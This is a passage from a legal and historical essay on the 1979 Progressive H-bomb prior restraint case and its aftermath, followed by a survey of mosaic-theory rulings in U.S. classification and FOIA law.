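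The magazine relied heavily on the Pentagon Papers decision, which Warren distinguished on three grounds. He said that the Pentagon Papers were historical, between three and twenty years old, that the government in 1971 had given no cogent reason to fear for national security beyond some embarrassment, and that a specific statute applied in 1979. The age of the documents is a real difference, but the remark about embarrassment is unfair to the 1971 Court, since Justice White, for one, had voted for the newspapers while expecting real damage. Warren called the statute the "most vital difference" and read its words "communicates, transmits or discloses" to include printing in a magazine, but he also wrote in his formal conclusions that he would have been justified in granting the injunction without any statute.

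He still had to fit the article into the exception that *Near* had left for wartime secrets such as troop movements. He wrote that war had changed since 1931 and that a nuclear war could begin without warning or preparation, so technical information about the hydrogen bomb was now analogous to the location of troops. The analogy works for the size of the harm, but not for how the harm comes about. An enemy who learns where a troopship is can sink it that week with weapons it already has. A nuclear war may start in minutes, but a government that reads a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb must first decide to build one, pay for it, and test it, probably several times and where other countries would see.

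### The disparity of risk

Warren decided the case by comparing the harm that a wrong ruling against each side could do. A wrong ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court can reverse a bad judgment and a legislature can repeal a bad law, but deaths are irreversible. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

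Warren's argument has the form of an expected-loss calculation, although he gave no numbers. Let *p* be the probability that publication leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, *H* the size of the catastrophe, and *C* the harm of wrongly silencing the magazine. A judge who wants to minimize the expected loss will grant the injunction whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

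If *C* is 1 and the catastrophe is 100 times as bad, the judge should act when its probability is above 1 in 100, and witnesses can reasonably argue over whether it is. If the catastrophe is a billion times as bad, the threshold falls to one in a billion, and no expert can show that a political risk is smaller than that.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that some government would rely on the article, a 1 in 10 chance that it would not have worked out the idea anyway, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that its bomb would then cause a nuclear war. The combined probability is one in a million. If *H* is a billion, the expected loss from publishing is 1,000, compared with a loss of 1 from suppression. If each of the three chances were ten times smaller, the two losses would be equal. If *H* is infinite, which is roughly what "annihilation for us all" suggests, any probability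 above zero is enough to favor suppression.

Such an argument fails only if one of the numbers in the chain is zero, so showing that the danger was remote would not have been enough. This helps explain why the defence put so much effort into arguing that the information was already in the public domain. Kidder's "nil" was a claim that the second number was zero, because a serious reader would find the secret without Morland's article.

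Taken by itself, the calculation would also justify suppressing Teller's encyclopedia article and the physics textbooks that Postol cited, since they too had some tiny chance of helping a foreign bomb program. It also leaves out the risks of suppression. Morland believed that secrecy protected the arms race from criticism and so made nuclear war more likely. If he was even slightly right, suppression also carried a small risk of enormous loss, and the answer depends on which risk is larger, though neither can be measured.

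It is still reasonable to take more care when the possible harm is greater, as people do with dams and aircraft. But the justices who wrote about prior restraint in 1971 had also required a minimum probability of harm. Justice Stewart required that disclosure "surely" cause the damage. The *Times*'s lawyers, as Goodale recalled, had conceded that a restraint might be proper when disaster was close to certain, and they warned that anything less "will risk having the exception swallow up the rule". The disparity of risk has this effect because, if *H* is large enough, it can justify a restraint even when the probability of harm is low.

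### Whether "could accelerate" is immediate harm

Warren said the government had also met Stewart's test, which he gave, without the word "surely", as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". He said the article "could possibly" provide enough information for a country to move faster, "could accelerate" its entry into the thermonuclear club, and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. Then, in Finding 21, he stated that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by accelerating the efforts of certain nations, but he did not explain the change from "could" to "will".

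The government's witnesses gave him little basis for the change. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore to "a substantial increase in the risk" of proliferation. According to another government affidavit, the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to get from a fission explosion to a thermonuclear weapon. Even if the article had halved that time for a country, the harm would still have been at least a year away, and longer if the country had not yet built a fission bomb.

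Warren had evidence of a possible harm that was grave, irreparable and slow. He thought that gravity could make up for slowness, and recalled how much it had mattered in the Second World War that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons came late. That is a serious argument for changing Stewart's test, but it does not show that the government had met it. Someone defending Warren could argue that the harm was immediate because the secret would be irretrievably lost on the day of publication. But the same is true of every secret anyone prints, including those in the Pentagon Papers, so the word "immediate" would no longer exclude anything.

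### Paper witnesses and a refused compromise

Warren took all the expert evidence in writing and held no hearing at which the lawyers could cross-examine the scientists, observing that courts customarily handle preliminary injunctions through affidavits. He also rejected a proposal, supported by the American Civil Liberties Union, for a panel of independent experts because he thought it would only "proliferate the opinions of experts" on each side.

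Warren already had plenty of expert opinions, but the experts disagreed about which concept appeared in which public document and what a competent reader would make of the documents together. Questioning could have narrowed that disagreement. Kidder put such questions to Bethe by post and had changed his position on two exhibits by the end of the summer. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment had been a practical test of the same sort for fission bombs. Nobody did anything comparable for Warren, who had to weigh Bethe's reputation against Postol's reasoning.

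Warren instead offered the parties mediation. The suggestion came from the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates. It had warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, including recombinant DNA, and thought that the two sides could settle them better out of court. Warren proposed a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge, which would have ten days to discuss the deletions with the parties. He adjourned until two o'clock that afternoon and said he would issue the injunction if either side refused.

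The magazine refused. Its lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court that the editors did not consider their First Amendment rights negotiable, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid a situation that "may well establish a dangerous precedent".

Warren's offer was less neutral than it looked, because the panel would have discussed which passages to cut, and the government had wanted cuts from the beginning. The editors believed that no official should have a say in the text, so for them even agreeing to discuss deletions would have meant losing. They also wanted a court fight. Morland later said he published partly to test the Atomic Energy Act in court, and the editors had promised him that they would go to the Supreme Court and defy its ruling if they lost. Warren issued the injunction that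 day. To his knowledge, it was the first prior restraint of its kind against a publication in American history.

### Finding 15

Two days later Warren signed his formal findings of fact. In Finding 15 he wrote that the article "contains concepts that are not found in the public realm". He acknowledged that the restricted portions also included information from "scattered public sources", but found the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything yet published. He added that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none of those sources correctly described the type the United States used.

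Warren had accepted the government's claim about the article's core, so he did not have to decide whether assembling public facts can make them censorable. His remarks about the author's skill and the blind alleys show that he had some sympathy for that idea, but his order already had another basis. A lawyer who wants to suppress a text made entirely of published facts can quote those remarks, though not as the reason the government won.

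The finding about a correct description comes closest to the compilation claim. If the right design was already in print among several wrong ones, Morland's contribution was to select it. But a foreign reader of the article would have had one more candidate design, and no way to know it was the right one until the government went to court.

Warren also did not say where the unpublished concepts had come from. If Morland inferred them from public drawings and physics textbooks, as he and Postol maintained, then the "core" was itself a product of compilation, and the government's two claims were about the same few lines of text. If he got them from people who knew the secret, as Rosengren and Grayson alleged in an affidavit that Morland could not read, then the case had little to do with assembling public facts. Under the born secret doctrine, the concepts were Restricted Data either way.

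## June 1979 to 1981: how the case ended and what it left

Warren's order of March 26 was a preliminary injunction, which holds only until a trial settles the case, but no trial took place. In June the defence returned to Warren with new evidence that the secret information was already public, and he heard the argument in closed court on June 12.

### Two reports on an open shelf

The best new evidence came from Dmitri Rotow, whose student paper the Department of Energy had classified in 1978 and who was now doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union. He found a 1956 weapons progress report from the Livermore laboratory on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it and a similar 1958 report by mistake, and the defence said that both had been open to visitors for several years. According to the June opinion of the U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin,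 the two sides agreed in writing that the 1958 report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

The defence argued that the government was "estopped", meaning that its earlier conduct barred it from suppressing material it had made public. It also filed two recent articles by Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, published on April 30 and May 1. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that Manning had gone to the public libraries of Milwaukee and of Waukegan, Illinois, where Manning lived. The defence wanted the judge to treat the articles as authoritative because Manning had written them with the lawsuit in mind.

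The government answered that only the two Livermore reports were authoritative, and that librarians had removed them as soon as the mistake was discovered. It dismissed the other publications as a "literature of speculation", too disjointed to mean anything. It argued that the injunction still protected something because no one else had printed an account as accurate and detailed as Morland's.

### Warren's tests for what is public

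Warren denied the motion on June 15. The Livermore reports were the harder problem, since anyone could have read them in the library. He relied on *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, a 1975 Fourth Circuit decision about a book on the CIA by former CIA officer Victor Marchetti. The Fourth Circuit had held that classified information is not in the public domain "unless there has been official disclosure of it". It reasoned that readers discount rumours and guesses in the press, but believe an official who is in a position to know.

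That reason does not fit the Livermore reports very well. They were official documents by people who designed the weapons, and no reader would have mistaken them for rumour. Warren answered that a release by mistake does not count as a disclosure. He cited two further cases, both suits by people asking an agency for records, for the rule that an earlier release should not bind the government if it later decides that further release would be dangerous. But refusing to hand out another copy of a document is a much smaller step than forbidding a private writer to print what he has worked out for himself. Marchetti's case was different too, because Marchetti, unlike Morland, had learned his secrets at the CIA and had signed a promise to keep them.

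Warren wrote that the reports had not entered the public domain "from a legal point of view". But the injunction was meant to prevent what foreign governments might learn, and a foreign scientist who had read the 1958 report in the library would have learned its contents whatever its legal status. After reading the affidavits on who had used the library, Warren could not tell whether another country's scientists or agents had obtained the data. He kept the injunction in force because nobody had shown that it had become ineffectual. A party who wants a judge to lift an order usually has to show what has changed, but the Supreme Court had put a heavy burden on the government in prior restraint cases, and here the lack of evidence counted against the publisher.

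Warren used a different test for the press articles. He acknowledged that the public literature might already have contained two of the three concepts in March. The only statement related to the third was a sentence in the *Sentinel*, which reported that *Fusion* magazine "suggests" that the bomb's inventors "may have come up with" something of the kind. Warren thought this too indirect and hesitant to be a "definitive affirmation". He saw a marked difference between specifying the three necessary concepts and "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important".

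Warren was describing selection and confirmation, although he did not use those words. A reader of the *Sentinel* and *Fusion* would have found the right idea among several others, with no way to tell which was right. This part of the June opinion comes closer to the compilation argument than anything he wrote in March. He had then described the article's core as concepts missing from the public record, but now he stressed that only Morland had all three together, in an account that was "comprehensive, accurate and detailed".

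The difficulty, as with Finding 15, is that a reader could not have known Morland's account was accurate either. Morland was the sort of uncertain source that the Fourth Circuit expected readers to discount. If Warren had applied the *Knopf* reasoning to Morland as he did to Manning, he would have had to ask why anyone should believe the article, and the answer was that the government had vouched for it in court.

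Warren softened his prediction of irreparable damage from "will result" in March to "would likely" in June. The defendants could not study the change because the government classified the June opinion and refused to let them read it (Parker 2009, First Amendment Encyclopedia).

### Confirmation by lawsuit

The four Argonne physicists who had reviewed Morland's draft in February could see that his general layout was plausible, but they could not tell whether it matched a real warhead or would even work. In March they learned from the newspapers and the court file that the layout was essentially right, because the government had made public sworn affidavits from Defense Secretary Harold Brown and its expert Jack Rosengren.

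On April 25 the physicists complained to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation. Their letter called the disclosure an apparent breach of security by the government and raised the possibility that it was deliberate. DeVolpi and colleagues later explained that no one could have deduced from public information that the description was correct.

The government's confirmation that the article was accurate has a simpler explanation than a deliberate leak. To win, the government had to show that publication would do harm, and an article that is wrong about the hydrogen bomb does no harm. Any lawsuit of this kind therefore requires the government to confirm the accuracy of the text it wants to suppress. But the government gave much of this confirmation under seal and could have given all of it that way, so the physicists had a fair complaint about the public affidavits.

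The injunction meanwhile kept the editors from helping reporters check published guesses about the article. Knoll told MPR that he could not discuss its contents, or confirm or deny anything that others had published, if this would give a clue to what the article said. Reporters could still check those guesses against what Rosengren had written.

It is uncertain how much damage the government's confirmation did. While the article stayed unpublished, a foreign government knew only that somebody had written a correct account and said he had got it from public sources. Even that was useful, as the news of Hiroshima was in 1945, because a weapons program could infer from it that searching the library was worth the trouble. Once the article appeared, readers would have both the text and the confirmation. DeVolpi and colleagues went further and concluded that without official verification Morland's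 material had "essentially no potential value to another nation", which seems too strong, because a capable group can test an unverified idea by calculation and, if it is right, is saved the work of thinking of it.

### Two letters reach print

Glenn's subcommittee held the physicists' letter for about five weeks and then sent it for comment to the Department of Energy, which classified it. By then the physicists had sent copies to major newspapers, with a note that they were for background and not for publication. On June 11 the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed excerpts. The Department obtained a court order against further publication, and the students printed the whole letter two days later. Parker counts seven newspapers that published it.

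The Department had some reason to classify the letter, odd as it is to classify a complaint about a security breach. The affidavits were long, and the letter showed which statements in them mattered.

One copy reached Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in Mountain View, California, who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had been running a contest in which people sent him hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. He submitted the entries to the Department for clearance, and the first one that it classified would win. On August 27 he wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to support Morland, whose article he had not seen, by showing how much an amateur could deduce. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists, including Edward Teller, who he believed had given away secrets. He was wrong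 about Teller, who was not the source of the information.

The Department classified Hansen's letter too and got a restraining order to keep the *Daily Californian* from printing it. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government it intended to publish parts of the letter and dared officials to stop it. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on Sunday, September 16, before the *Tribune* could.

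Hansen's design was an imperfect version of the independent test that nobody had arranged for Warren in March. Hansen was a second amateur who, working from public sources and without Morland's text, produced a design that the government thought worth classifying. But his design was not as good as Morland's, and he had worked while the case was in the news and with the physicists' letter in hand. Energy officials suspected that he had more help than that. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the officials saw similarities of language between Hansen's letter and the government's secret briefs. Alexander DeVolpi and Gerald Marsh, two of the Argonne physicists, had clearances to read both and could find none. They were among the suspects, so their denial does not settle the matter, but nobody has produced evidence against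 it.

The officials had the same suspicion about Manning, because his articles repeated some of Morland's mistakes. Shared mistakes are often good evidence of copying, but they are weaker evidence here because two people who read the same faulty encyclopedia can repeat its mistakes independently. Manning's managing editor offered that explanation.

### The government withdraws

After the June ruling, the magazine appealed and asked the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court for an early hearing, but both refused. The magazine's lawyers had waived the right to an expedited appeal, which Morland and the editors learned only from the court, so the injunction stayed in force through the summer.

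Over those months the press turned against the government's case. On March 11 the *New York Times* had called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", but by March 25 it was arguing that the government had failed to prove its case. In May the board of the American Society of Newspaper Editors voted unanimously to join the appeal. When three judges heard the case in Chicago in mid-September, the government made a new, broader argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The *Chicago Tribune*, which had no liberal sympathies, objected that many of the dangers people now faced involved technical disputes.

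The judges never ruled on that argument. On September 17, the day after the Hansen letter appeared, the government moved to drop the case, saying the letter had made the secret public.

The official explanation is hard to reconcile with the tests the government had won on in June. No official had deliberately disclosed the contents of Hansen's letter. Hansen was a hobbyist reporting his own deductions, some of them wrong. By Warren's standards the letter was further speculation, and Morland's article should have remained the only comprehensive and accurate account. Either the June tests did not measure whether a secret was out, or the government had other reasons for stopping. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government was relieved to withdraw, because the letter let it avoid a likely defeat and keep the born secret doctrine intact. They were partisans, but their explanation fits the facts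 better than the official one.

In November, Knoll wrote in The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* that the editors were "vigorously resisting" an attempt to prevent a ruling on the issues. They also objected to the government's request to keep some of the court papers secret permanently. According to Babcock and O'Toole, the government made this request because it considered some of its own filings "more sensitive than the Morland article". That is quite believable, because the experts had to give the judge a more precise account to explain why a vague one was dangerous.

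Writers disagree about how the appeal ended. Parker writes that the Seventh Circuit "vacated" the injunction, which would mean that the judges set it aside. The court's published entry for October 1, 1979 consists of two docket numbers and the word "DISMISSED", with no opinion. The injunction did end, since the magazine printed the article in its November issue, but the entry contains no finding on whether Warren was right. A month later Morland published corrections that the lawsuit had helped him make, based partly on the 1956 Livermore report and the Hansen letter.

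### No prosecution, and no new law on private ideas

A publisher who escapes an injunction can still face a criminal trial, as Justice White had warned in 1971. The Justice Department announced a preliminary inquiry into possible violations of the Atomic Energy Act and of the court orders, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*. Energy officials were more interested in finding the leaker than in punishing the *Madison Press Connection*. Robert Keuch, a Justice Department specialist in espionage cases, told Babcock and O'Toole that prosecutors had used the Act only once, against a conventional spy. Some of his colleagues thought any new prosecution would be flawed because the government had admitted releasing many of the same secrets itself. The government's mistake in the library, which Warren had held legally irrelevant, would probably have mattered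 a good deal to a jury.

In September 1980 the Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. The litigation formally ended the same day, after the parties agreed on what to do with the sealed papers.

Glenn's subcommittee and a House subcommittee on government information held hearings on the case and examined the born secret doctrine, but left it unchanged. Congress did amend the Act in these years to let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, withhold "safeguards information" about how those plants protect their material. Allan Adler noted in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change* that the Department of Energy resented the proposal, partly because it did not include the Department. The amendment did not clarify whether Restricted Data includes a private person's deductions.

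### What precedent remains

The case left only two legal opinions, both by District Judge Warren and both about a preliminary injunction. A judge ruling on a preliminary injunction uses incomplete evidence to estimate which side is likely to win, and can reach a different conclusion at trial. District court opinions do not bind other courts. No higher court reviewed Warren's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, his use of the Pentagon Papers decision or his tests for whether information is public.

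Lawyers still cite Warren's ruling because they have little other precedent. Griffin, writing in 2018 about CIA documents that WikiLeaks had published, noted that the Supreme Court had issued no recent decision on prior restraint and national security, and used the ruling as a guide to how a court might decide. In September 1979, Anthony Lewis of the *New York Times* had called the six months of restraint "a dangerous precedent ready for use" by later administrations. He was right that they would be able to cite the case, but it is less persuasive than its fame suggests, because a lawyer who cites it must also explain why the government abandoned it on appeal.

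The ruling has always had defenders, some of them unlikely. Alexander Bickel, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the *Times*, had told the court in 1971 that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. The *Washington Post* called the case "a real First Amendment loser" in March 1979 and urged the magazine to forget about publishing. *Transcript of Weapons of Mass Destruction, National Security, and a Free Press* (Rudenstine, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2005) records James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy at the time of the case, recalling that editorial at an anniversary symposium at the Cardozo law school. Frank Tuerkheimer, who had signed the government's papers as U.S. Attorney, also spoke. The Cardozo Law Review printed the transcript alongside papers by Morland and by Ray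 Kidder, the Livermore physicist who had testified for the magazine.

Much of this support was for the view that Morland should not have published. Entin (1980), in a law review note subtitled *The Faustian Bargain and the First Amendment*, pointed out that Warren had to decide whether publication was legal, not whether it was wise. By that distinction, the *Post*'s advice to the editors was irrelevant to the ruling, but Bickel's concession was still relevant because it was about the law. The best defence of Warren is procedural. In March, a Nobel laureate had sworn that the secret was intact, and Warren could lift an injunction later but could not undo publication. That defence is weaker for June, when he knew about the library shelf and still kept the order in place.

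Historians have been more interested in what the case revealed about secrecy. According to Secrecy News (2021), Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, devotes a chapter to Morland, Hansen and another researcher, Bill Arkin, as "anti-secrecy" activists who defied or got round the controls for different reasons. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the book for Physics Today, Wilson (2021) listed questions the case had raised, including whether something a man without clearance could uncover had been a secret, and whether the government had leaked it by trying to suppress his drawings. On Wilson's reading, Wellerstein treats such tensions as impossible to resolve. A court, unlike a historian, must answer the first question, and Warren's two opinions show how much the answer depends on the definition of "public".

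### Did the predicted harm come?

Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, when Warren warned that the article could help another country get one sooner. Whether any country has joined them since is still in dispute. India said that one of its tests in May 1998 was thermonuclear, but outside seismologists and some Indian scientists doubted that the device had worked as intended. North Korea said its September 2017 test was also thermonuclear, and the size of the explosion is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

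Neither case looks like the acceleration Warren had in mind. If India's claim is true, the country took 24 years to get from a fission explosion to a thermonuclear one, 19 of them after Morland's article appeared. The existing powers had taken two to nine years. North Korea, which first tested a fission device in 2006, took 11 years, also longer than the existing powers, although the article had been in libraries the whole time. Either country might have taken even longer without the article, and weapons programs are unlikely to disclose which magazines helped them.

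The record is evidence against the finding that publication "will" cause immediate damage, because that damage should have been visible, but it is very weak evidence against the more careful claim that publication "could" help somebody. Suppose officials had put the chance of an extra country having the hydrogen bomb by now at 10 percent, and the defence had put it at zero. If no extra country had the bomb, someone who began evenly divided between the two views should now give the officials' view a probability of about 47 percent, because that view gave this outcome a 90 percent chance. If the officials had put the risk at one in a million, decades without an extra hydrogen power would make no noticeable difference.

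The article's effect also cannot be isolated. Before the November issue came out, the Livermore reports had been publicly available, the government had vouched for Morland's account, and newspapers had published the Hansen letter. A country that learned something in 1979 could have learned it from any of these, and some countries may have learned nothing because they were not trying.

Experts were still arguing about the same kind of harm in 1999, when Sam Cohen, a retired weapons designer, attacked a congressional report on Chinese espionage for printing a coloured drawing of an American warhead. He called it "an extremely useful blueprint" for Pakistan or India. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999) found little in the drawing beyond what *The Progressive* had published, including at least one of Morland's original errors. Allen Thomson, a former CIA scientist, thought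 such a picture might have given away important concepts in the 1950s or 1960s, but that much had changed since then. Cohen had not known that *U.S. News & World Report* had already printed the drawing in 1995. A congressman blamed the 1995 publication on a leak by the Secretary of Energy, although the credit line named the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, as the source. Like Hans Bethe in 1979, Cohen knew the secret well but had lost track of how much of it was already in print.

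## Mosaic theory in classification law, from 1972 to the present

The government's 1979 argument about assembled public facts resembles one that has been far more successful in the law of official secrets. Under this theory, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, items that are harmless individually can reveal something harmful when combined. Agencies use it mostly against requests under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records. Exemption 1 of the Act protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and part of Exemption 7 protects records whose release could interfere with law enforcement. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the judge usually decides based on the agency's sworn statements.

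An agency that wins a suit over records it has withheld keeps those records but does not restrict anyone's speech. Judges have therefore been able to accept the mosaic theory in these suits without facing the First Amendment problem that *The Progressive* posed.

### From a CIA memoir to the September 11 detainees

The best-known statement of the theory comes from a case about speech, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti had promised in writing to keep the CIA's secrets. After he resigned in 1969, he published a spy novel, then offered publishers an article and a nonfiction book about the agency. The CIA obtained an injunction requiring him to submit his writing for review. The Fourth Circuit upheld the injunction for classified information that was not yet public.

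The court had no particular passage to review, so it was deciding who should judge the CIA's future cuts. Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth thought judges were badly placed to do it. He wrote that the importance of one item may depend on many others, and that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter greatly to somebody with "a broad view of the scene". The CIA first demanded 339 cuts, and the book came out in 1974 with 168 blank spaces.

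Haynsworth was surely right that context changes what a fact reveals, but judges can still review classification decisions, because an agency can show them the context in private. Three years later, after Congress had strengthened judicial review of classification, the same court allowed judges to check whether the CIA's cuts were justified, though it told them to presume that officials had done their job properly.

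In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, wanted the names and fees of private lawyers the CIA had hired. The CIA argued that a foreign intelligence service could watch the lawyers and could infer the size and nature of a covert operation from a large legal bill. The D.C. Circuit agreed, comparing a piece of intelligence to a jigsaw piece, which may help to place other pieces even if it shows nothing by itself. The inference from fees is shaky, since a small operation can produce a large lawsuit, but the court did not ask the CIA to demonstrate it. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act still cites *Halperin* for the rule that an agency's account of future harm "must always be speculative to some extent".

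The Supreme Court adopted the theory in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). John Sims and Sidney Wolfe had asked who carried out the research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. The CIA named the institutions that agreed to be identified but withheld the names of the other institutions and the individual researchers. It relied on Exemption 3 and a 1947 statute that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, and it let the CIA withhold the institutions' names too because a foreign intelligence service could use them to work out who the researchers were.

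This is among the easiest to believe of the mosaic claims the courts accepted in these years, because the missing pieces are public staff lists and scientific journals, and few people at a given university would have worked on the subject. Chief Justice Warren Burger also wrote, in support of the decision, that the director deserved great deference because he knew "the whole picture" and judges do not. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, accepted the result but thought the Court had defined an intelligence source too broadly. He would have preferred to make the CIA defend its secrecy under Exemption 1, which requires it to show that it classified the information properly.

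The theory went furthest in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges and others as criminal suspects or witnesses. Civil liberties groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and for when, where and why each person was arrested. The Justice Department relied on Exemption 7, arguing that a full list would give terrorists a composite picture of the investigation. A district judge ordered the department to release the names, but the D.C. Circuit reversed her 2–1.

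Some names were already public, and the detainees were free to talk to reporters. The majority answered that scattered disclosures do not make a complete official list harmless. That is a good point, because a terrorist group could use a complete list, but not a newspaper's partial one, to learn which of its members the government had not found. The list would be much less useful, though, if few of the detainees had anything to do with terrorism, and the government had not shown that many did. Judge David Tatel wrote in dissent that the court had "converted deference into acquiescence" by filling the gaps in the government's evidence with its own assumptions.

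Judges were more divided in 2002, when the government used mosaic theory to justify closing deportation hearings to the press. Newspapers claimed a First Amendment right to attend. The Sixth Circuit rejected a blanket closure, partly because it saw no limit to the argument, which could justify closing almost any government proceeding. The Third Circuit accepted the closure by two votes to one, although it acknowledged that the feared harms were somewhat speculative.

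### Twelve thousand unclassified entries

Judge Edward Becker, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion on the deportation hearings, had examined the theory much more closely fifteen years earlier. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, had asked the Department of Defense for its Technical Abstract Bulletins, which came out every two weeks and listed research reports by the Department's scientists and contractors. The reports were classified or had limited distribution, but their entries in the bulletins were unclassified. The Department left out Top Secret reports and any entry that would itself have disclosed a secret.

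In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, the Department argued that someone who had all the entries could see where American weapons research was heading. Becker (1987) accepted this in principle. The Committee had asked for at least the harmless parts, since the Freedom of Information Act normally requires an agency to release whatever it can separate from the secret material. Becker replied that requiring this would abolish the mosaic theory, because an agency needs the theory only for material that is harmless when each piece is taken alone. If an entry were itself classified, the Department could withhold it without mentioning the others.

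Becker then observed that neither side had explained how a collection of harmless entries does harm, and he tried to work it out. The order in which reports appeared might be revealing, but the Department could prevent that by deleting the dates. The number of entries might also be the problem. A few entries would do no damage, but at some point a reader could guess the whole picture, as with a jigsaw puzzle that still has gaps. In theory the Department should release entries until just before the picture became "guessable". Becker did not want to name that number, and he did not find the Department's judgment that it could not release the set implausible.

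The Department also feared what readers would learn when a project disappeared from the bulletins. The Committee answered that nobody could tell whether the Department had abandoned the project or made it Top Secret. Becker thought this answer unsatisfactory, because a hostile country would still know where to direct its spies. Suppose that the bulletins list 100 projects one year and 10 of them are missing the next, 5 because the Department abandoned them and 5 because it made them Top Secret. A reader cannot tell which are which, but has only 10 projects to investigate instead of 100, and half of those 10 are Top Secret.

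Finally, Becker raised the possibility that a knowledgeable reader could infer something from several reports on related topics. That depended on how much information each entry contained, and the evidence on this conflicted. The Committee's expert, David Johnson, had read 4 of the 26 bulletins for 1983 and swore that "very few" reports had summaries. Paul Robey, for the Department, found that 9,083 of that year's 12,334 entries, or about 74 percent, included an abstract.

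Bad luck in sampling cannot explain so large a difference. The opinion estimates that Johnson reviewed about 475 entries, but that is the average for a single issue, so four issues should have held about 1,900. Either way, Johnson would have seen hundreds of abstracts if Robey's figure had applied to the printed bulletins. But Robey had counted entries in a computer file that changed over time, because his agency did not keep copies of the bulletins. The Department was asking the court to defer to its view of a compilation whose contents it could not describe exactly.

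Becker therefore set aside the ruling for the Department and sent the case back for the lower court to find out how many entries had abstracts. He expected to rule for the Department if the share was significant. Judge Leonard Garth dissented, arguing that the majority had already accepted that even the titles could be dangerous together, so the number of abstracts made no difference. Garth had found an inconsistency, since Becker admitted that he might have to defer even if most entries had no abstract. But Becker was right to ask about the abstracts, because they reveal more than titles alone, and the court could not say much about the risk without knowing how many there were.

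Johnson had also sworn that a significant number of the entries appeared in almost the same form in a government catalogue available in public libraries. Becker told the lower court to look into this as well. He wrote in a footnote that there might be no problem if the catalogue had the same entries in the same arrangement, but that a reader might still learn something from the bulletins' version if the arrangement differed.

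This is the compilation argument in its purest form, because every entry in question would already be on a library shelf. The bulletins still seem to add information, because they listed only reports that were classified or restricted. A reader could infer from an entry that the Department considered the work sensitive, which would not have been possible with a catalogue that lacked that restriction.

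### The two conditions of section 1.7(e)

When Becker wrote, Ronald Reagan's executive order let officials classify information that could cause damage "in the context of other information". Bill Clinton's 1995 order introduced a more precise rule for compilations, which Barack Obama kept in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526. An agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets "the standards for classification under this order" and is not "otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

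Suppose the State Department holds three unclassified records. A driver's log shows that a senior diplomat visited the same hotel on four Fridays. A payroll sheet shows overtime for a Norwegian interpreter on those days. An expense record shows that the office that handles fishing disputes paid for four lunches at the hotel. A reader who compares the three records will conclude that the United States is holding unannounced talks with Norway about fishing.

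To meet the first condition, an authorized official must place that conclusion in one of the order's categories and identify the damage that disclosure would do. Foreign relations is one category, and the damage might be that Norway would leave the talks if they became public. If the records showed only that the diplomat was having an affair with the interpreter, the connection would be new and embarrassing, but the order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

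The second condition fails if one of the records reveals the talks by itself. If the lunch receipt reads "Norwegian delegation", the official may be able to classify the receipt, but cannot use section 1.7(e) to classify all three records on the basis of information the receipt already reveals.

Binding 500 travel records together with a good index meets neither of the order's conditions. The volume might save a foreign analyst a week, but it does not reveal a new association, as the order requires. Learned Hand made a similar distinction in *Heine* in 1945, when he held that it was not a crime to make public facts "more readily available for use".

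Hard cases depend on how officials interpret the word "reveals". The same log, payroll sheet and receipts could have an innocent explanation, such as a visit by a Norwegian choir. A strict reading of the order would require the records to establish that the talks took place, but officials are likely to think it enough that the records suggest them. *Classified National Security Information* (2010), a directive from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, does not require officials to describe the damage in writing when they decide to classify. They must be able to justify the decision in writing if somebody later challenges it.

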